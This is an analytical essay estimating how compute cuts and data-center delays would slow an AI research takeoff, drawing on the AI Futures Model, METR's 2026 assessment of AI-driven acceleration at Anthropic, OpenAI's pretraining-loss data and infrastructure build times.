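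The effect of a delay depends heavily on whether AI researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Better algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, because they raise the standard for a frontier model by the same factor. Small experiments can miss the value of an idea, and Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a way to save memory. When researchers introduced it in 2019, they tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, and its benefits became clear only as models grew. An AI restricted to small experiments might have discarded the idea, though a very good researcher might have predicted that memory would run short.

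### A tenfold cut in research compute

The dispute over σ is about whether AI can take off without new chips, which is a separate question from what happens when a company loses chips. If AI does nearly all the research, a company that loses half its chips can run only half as many experiments and half as many AI researchers. Both inputs in the formula above halve, so research effort halves whatever the value of σ. Substitution therefore helps a company much more when its compute has stopped growing than when its compute has shrunk.

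A 2026 analysis built on the AI Futures Model estimates how much a large cut in compute would slow a takeoff. It compares two companies that reach the same milestone and get no more compute afterward. One keeps all its compute, and the other keeps a tenth, split in the usual proportions among experiments, AI researchers and training. The second company takes about six times as long to reach the next milestone, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

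Capability depends on E, the effective compute that has gone into the company's best model. It grows according to:

dE/dt = T × S

T is the number of operations the company uses for training each year, and S is the efficiency of its software. An algorithm invented today makes every new operation more useful, but it can't improve a training run that finished last year.

Many takeoff models multiply all past training compute by today's software efficiency, which handles a sudden cut in compute badly. If the forecaster cuts past compute tenfold, the company's best AI system instantly gets worse in the model, even though the company would still have it. If the forecaster leaves past compute alone, new algorithms improve old training runs without using any new compute, so the model understates the effect of the cut.

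Dividing both sides by E gives the pace of progress, g = T × S ÷ E. A tenfold cut in T therefore slows progress tenfold at first. After that, the pace changes according to:

dg/dt = g × (n − g)

Here n is the growth rate of T × S. With the hardware fixed, that is just the growth rate of software. As long as software improves faster than E grows, the pace recovers, until the two grow at the same rate. The lasting slowdown therefore depends on how much the cut slows software:

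growth of S = R ÷ S^β

If research effort, R, is proportional to experiment compute raised to the power a, a tenfold cut in that compute reduces R by a factor of 10^a, or about 3.2 when a = 0.5. This smaller drop is the main reason the slowdown is less than tenfold.

A second effect makes the slowdown worse. A company with less hardware needs better software to reach the same capability, and finding it means working through more of the hard ideas. Combining the two effects gives the slowdown, N:

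N = 10^((a + β) ÷ (1 + β))

With a = 0.5 and β = 1, N is 5.6. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly (β = 0.3), N falls to 4.1, and if it rises faster (β = 3), N increases to 7.5. N is 3.2 if ideas don't get harder to find at all, and approaches 10 if they get harder to find extremely fast.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress. Faster progress from the same inputs implies a lower β, and so a smaller slowdown. The other main input, a, comes from a poll of AI researchers, which is fairly thin evidence. The timing of the cut matters less. The estimate stays between about 5 and 6 if the cut comes at any point during a takeoff, and drops to about 5 if it comes two years before an Automated Coder.

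The analysis treats AI development as one continuous training run, so the smaller company never has to start a model from scratch. A real company sometimes would have to, which would be very slow with a tenth of the chips, so the true slowdown is probably somewhat larger than estimated.

Construction delays cut a developer's compute by less than 90%. The same formula gives a rough estimate for these smaller cuts, assuming the takeoff would otherwise last 12 months.

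| Research compute compared with plan | Slowdown (80% interval) | Length of the takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 1.16 times (1.11–1.18) | 14 months |
| 50% | 1.7 times (1.5–1.9) | 21 months |
| 10% | 6 times (3.5–8) | 6 years |

The 83% case matches a developer that triples its compute every year but receives 40% of each addition six months late. The table is based on a shortage that lasts for the whole takeoff, so it is pessimistic for a site that will open in a few months.

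Halting compute growth before the takeoff can have an even larger effect. In an earlier run of the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's settings, freezing experimental and training compute at the start of 2027 delayed the Automated Coder from 2030 to 2039 and lengthened the takeoff that followed from 16 months to well over five years. The result depends heavily on when the freeze begins, and no plausible construction delay would stop compute growth completely.

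### Why six weeks cost only two or three days

By comparison, Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to one pretraining run sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The delay sets Anthropic back so little because the company keeps its chips. Its human and AI researchers can keep running experiments, and reinforcement learning can still improve the existing models. When the run starts, it uses algorithms that have had six more weeks of improvement. A company that lost 90% of its research compute for the same six weeks would make only about one week of progress, so it would fall about five weeks behind.

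Delays that affect every model matter more, but as Gould and Bostock point out, research still continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

A late data center is usually more like the cut in compute, because the developer can't use the missing chips for anything. But the cut is small and temporary. A developer with 83% of its planned compute for six months in the middle of a takeoff would fall about a month behind, though a month could then bring as much progress as half a year does now.

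When a site is late, the developer can postpone its next big model and keep its existing compute for experiments, so that the delay mostly holds up a training run instead of slowing research. This works well if the site was meant for one pretraining run, since the final run takes only a small share of research compute. It works less well if several sites are late, or if the developer was counting on the new chips to run its AI researchers.

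### METR's look inside Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR staff also spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

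Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR doesn't take payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but a chip shortage might not show up until AI does more of the work.

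Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Progress also comes from training compute, so algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If experiments and labor matter equally and σ is 1, that takes four to nine times as much labor. Ideas also run out faster, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff report that AI makes them about 12 times as fast.

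If Cotra is right, a tenfold gain in labor only doubles the pace of progress, so compute is already holding researchers back. But this is weak evidence about how much compute will limit progress as labor keeps growing. With ten times the labor, a σ of 1 and a σ of 0.83 give almost the same speedup, 3.2 and 2.8 times. At 1,000 times the labor, which no company has reached, the speedups differ by a factor of three.

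Anthropic's growing stock of chips could explain more of the acceleration than METR thinks. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. His formula makes software progress proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, compute accounts for 45% of the gain, and he concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. On his account, Anthropic needs new data centers to keep up its pace, so delays in building them would slow its progress.

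Another critic, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, doubts in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that AI caused the acceleration. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and AI agents were too weak at the time to explain that. Anthropic may have gained the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds, in three of the four measures it tested, that the earlier acceleration coincided with reasoning models. METR's figure falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. That fits this explanation fairly well, though METR also suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low.

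### Forecasts for 2027 and capacity due in 2028

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days of METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

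They then used several methods to estimate when an AI could replace all of a company's human researchers.

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that reach 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the growth of AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
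| Extending the share of research tasks that AI automates at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's assessment was the biggest influence on the forecasts and Anthropic supplied much of the other data. Any mistake METR made about how much of the acceleration is due to AI also carries over into the forecasts.

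If these dates are right, delaying a data center due in late 2028 can't hold up the automation of AI research, because that will already have happened. The delay could still slow what follows. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all office work arrives before 2028, so even that milestone might come before the site opens. The delay would then mainly limit how many people and companies could use such systems.

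If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress may continue at its new pace without accelerating further. Most of the milestones would then come later, and the capacity due in 2028 would arrive in time to affect them. If Tadepalli is right, research could still speed up, but only as fast as new chips arrive.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's pretraining losses are the other main sign of acceleration. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to this data. The fitted loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

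That doesn't mean OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast, because the loss leaves out reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capabilities, a difference due mostly to reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that two capability indexes don't show the same break as the loss because models differ in how well they use a longer answer.

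Late progress arriving all at once could also explain the break. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research in a single model around March 2026. By then, OpenAI also had far more compute than its earlier runs had used. On this view, ordinary human research and unused chips produced the jump, and OpenAI can't repeat it.

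The loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after February, whereas two years of progress at the old rate would lower it by only 0.044. But the old rate understates normal progress because it includes the years when pretraining had stalled, and the unused compute could account for much of the remaining difference. OpenAI's data can't separate this explanation from faster research by AI.

How much late data centers slow progress depends on which explanation is right. If AI found better algorithms, pretraining could keep improving quickly on existing chips. If OpenAI caught up by using compute it already had, that reserve will run out, and further gains will depend on new sites such as the Stargate campuses due in 2028.

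### Chips, factories and power plants in a fast takeoff

Computing power limits how many AI researchers a developer can run, even with excellent software. Epoch AI estimated that the world's computing power at the end of 2025 could produce 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second with an open-weight model. Colossus 2 has about a tenth of that computing power, so it could run between 500,000 and 20 million AI researchers if each writes 100 tokens a second. A frontier model probably needs more compute per token, which would lower the number, but capacity to run agents has also been growing faster than computing power.

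A large developer that lost one such site would still have far more AI researchers than human ones. The lost experiments would probably matter more than the lost AI researchers, because a million researchers can't learn much from a few hundred large experiments a month, and another million wouldn't help much.

A fast takeoff would also end before much new infrastructure could be built. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years, and large gas turbines and new chip factories usually take at least four. If AI automates research in September 2027 and the takeoff lasts a year, a data center started when the takeoff began would open about a year after it ended. The takeoff would therefore depend on chips already running and chips bound for sites already under construction.

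Very capable AI could shorten some of these times. It could design a substation or prepare a permit application in hours, and investors who had seen AI automate research would be less likely to wait for proof before funding the next step. But permit agencies would still have to hold hearings, and factories can make transformers only as fast as their machines and steel supplies allow. Robots might eventually build factories faster, but the robots would have to be built first. A delay at a nearly finished site therefore matters more in a fast takeoff than the cancellation of a site planned for 2030.

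If many delayed sites open together, progress could speed up suddenly. Five Stargate campuses, totaling about 8 GW, are due for completion in late 2028. Their buildings should open in stages, but a shared delay, such as a transformer shortage, could push many of the openings into the same few months.

In the equations for the tenfold cut, if a company doubles its chips overnight, its pace of progress doubles at first, then settles at about 1.7 times the old pace. Its models don't improve overnight, because it still has to train them. The increase is larger if the company has saved up ideas it couldn't test or use. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call such a reserve an overhang and describe how a company that was held back could catch up very quickly once it is free to use that reserve.

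Catching up would normally bring the company back towards the path it would have followed without the delay, not far beyond it. In a forecast of when AI reaches a given level, the faster progress after the late opening then offsets part of the earlier loss. The same progress is harder to oversee when it happens in fewer months, though Larsen and colleagues argue that the extra time beforehand can still make the delay worthwhile.
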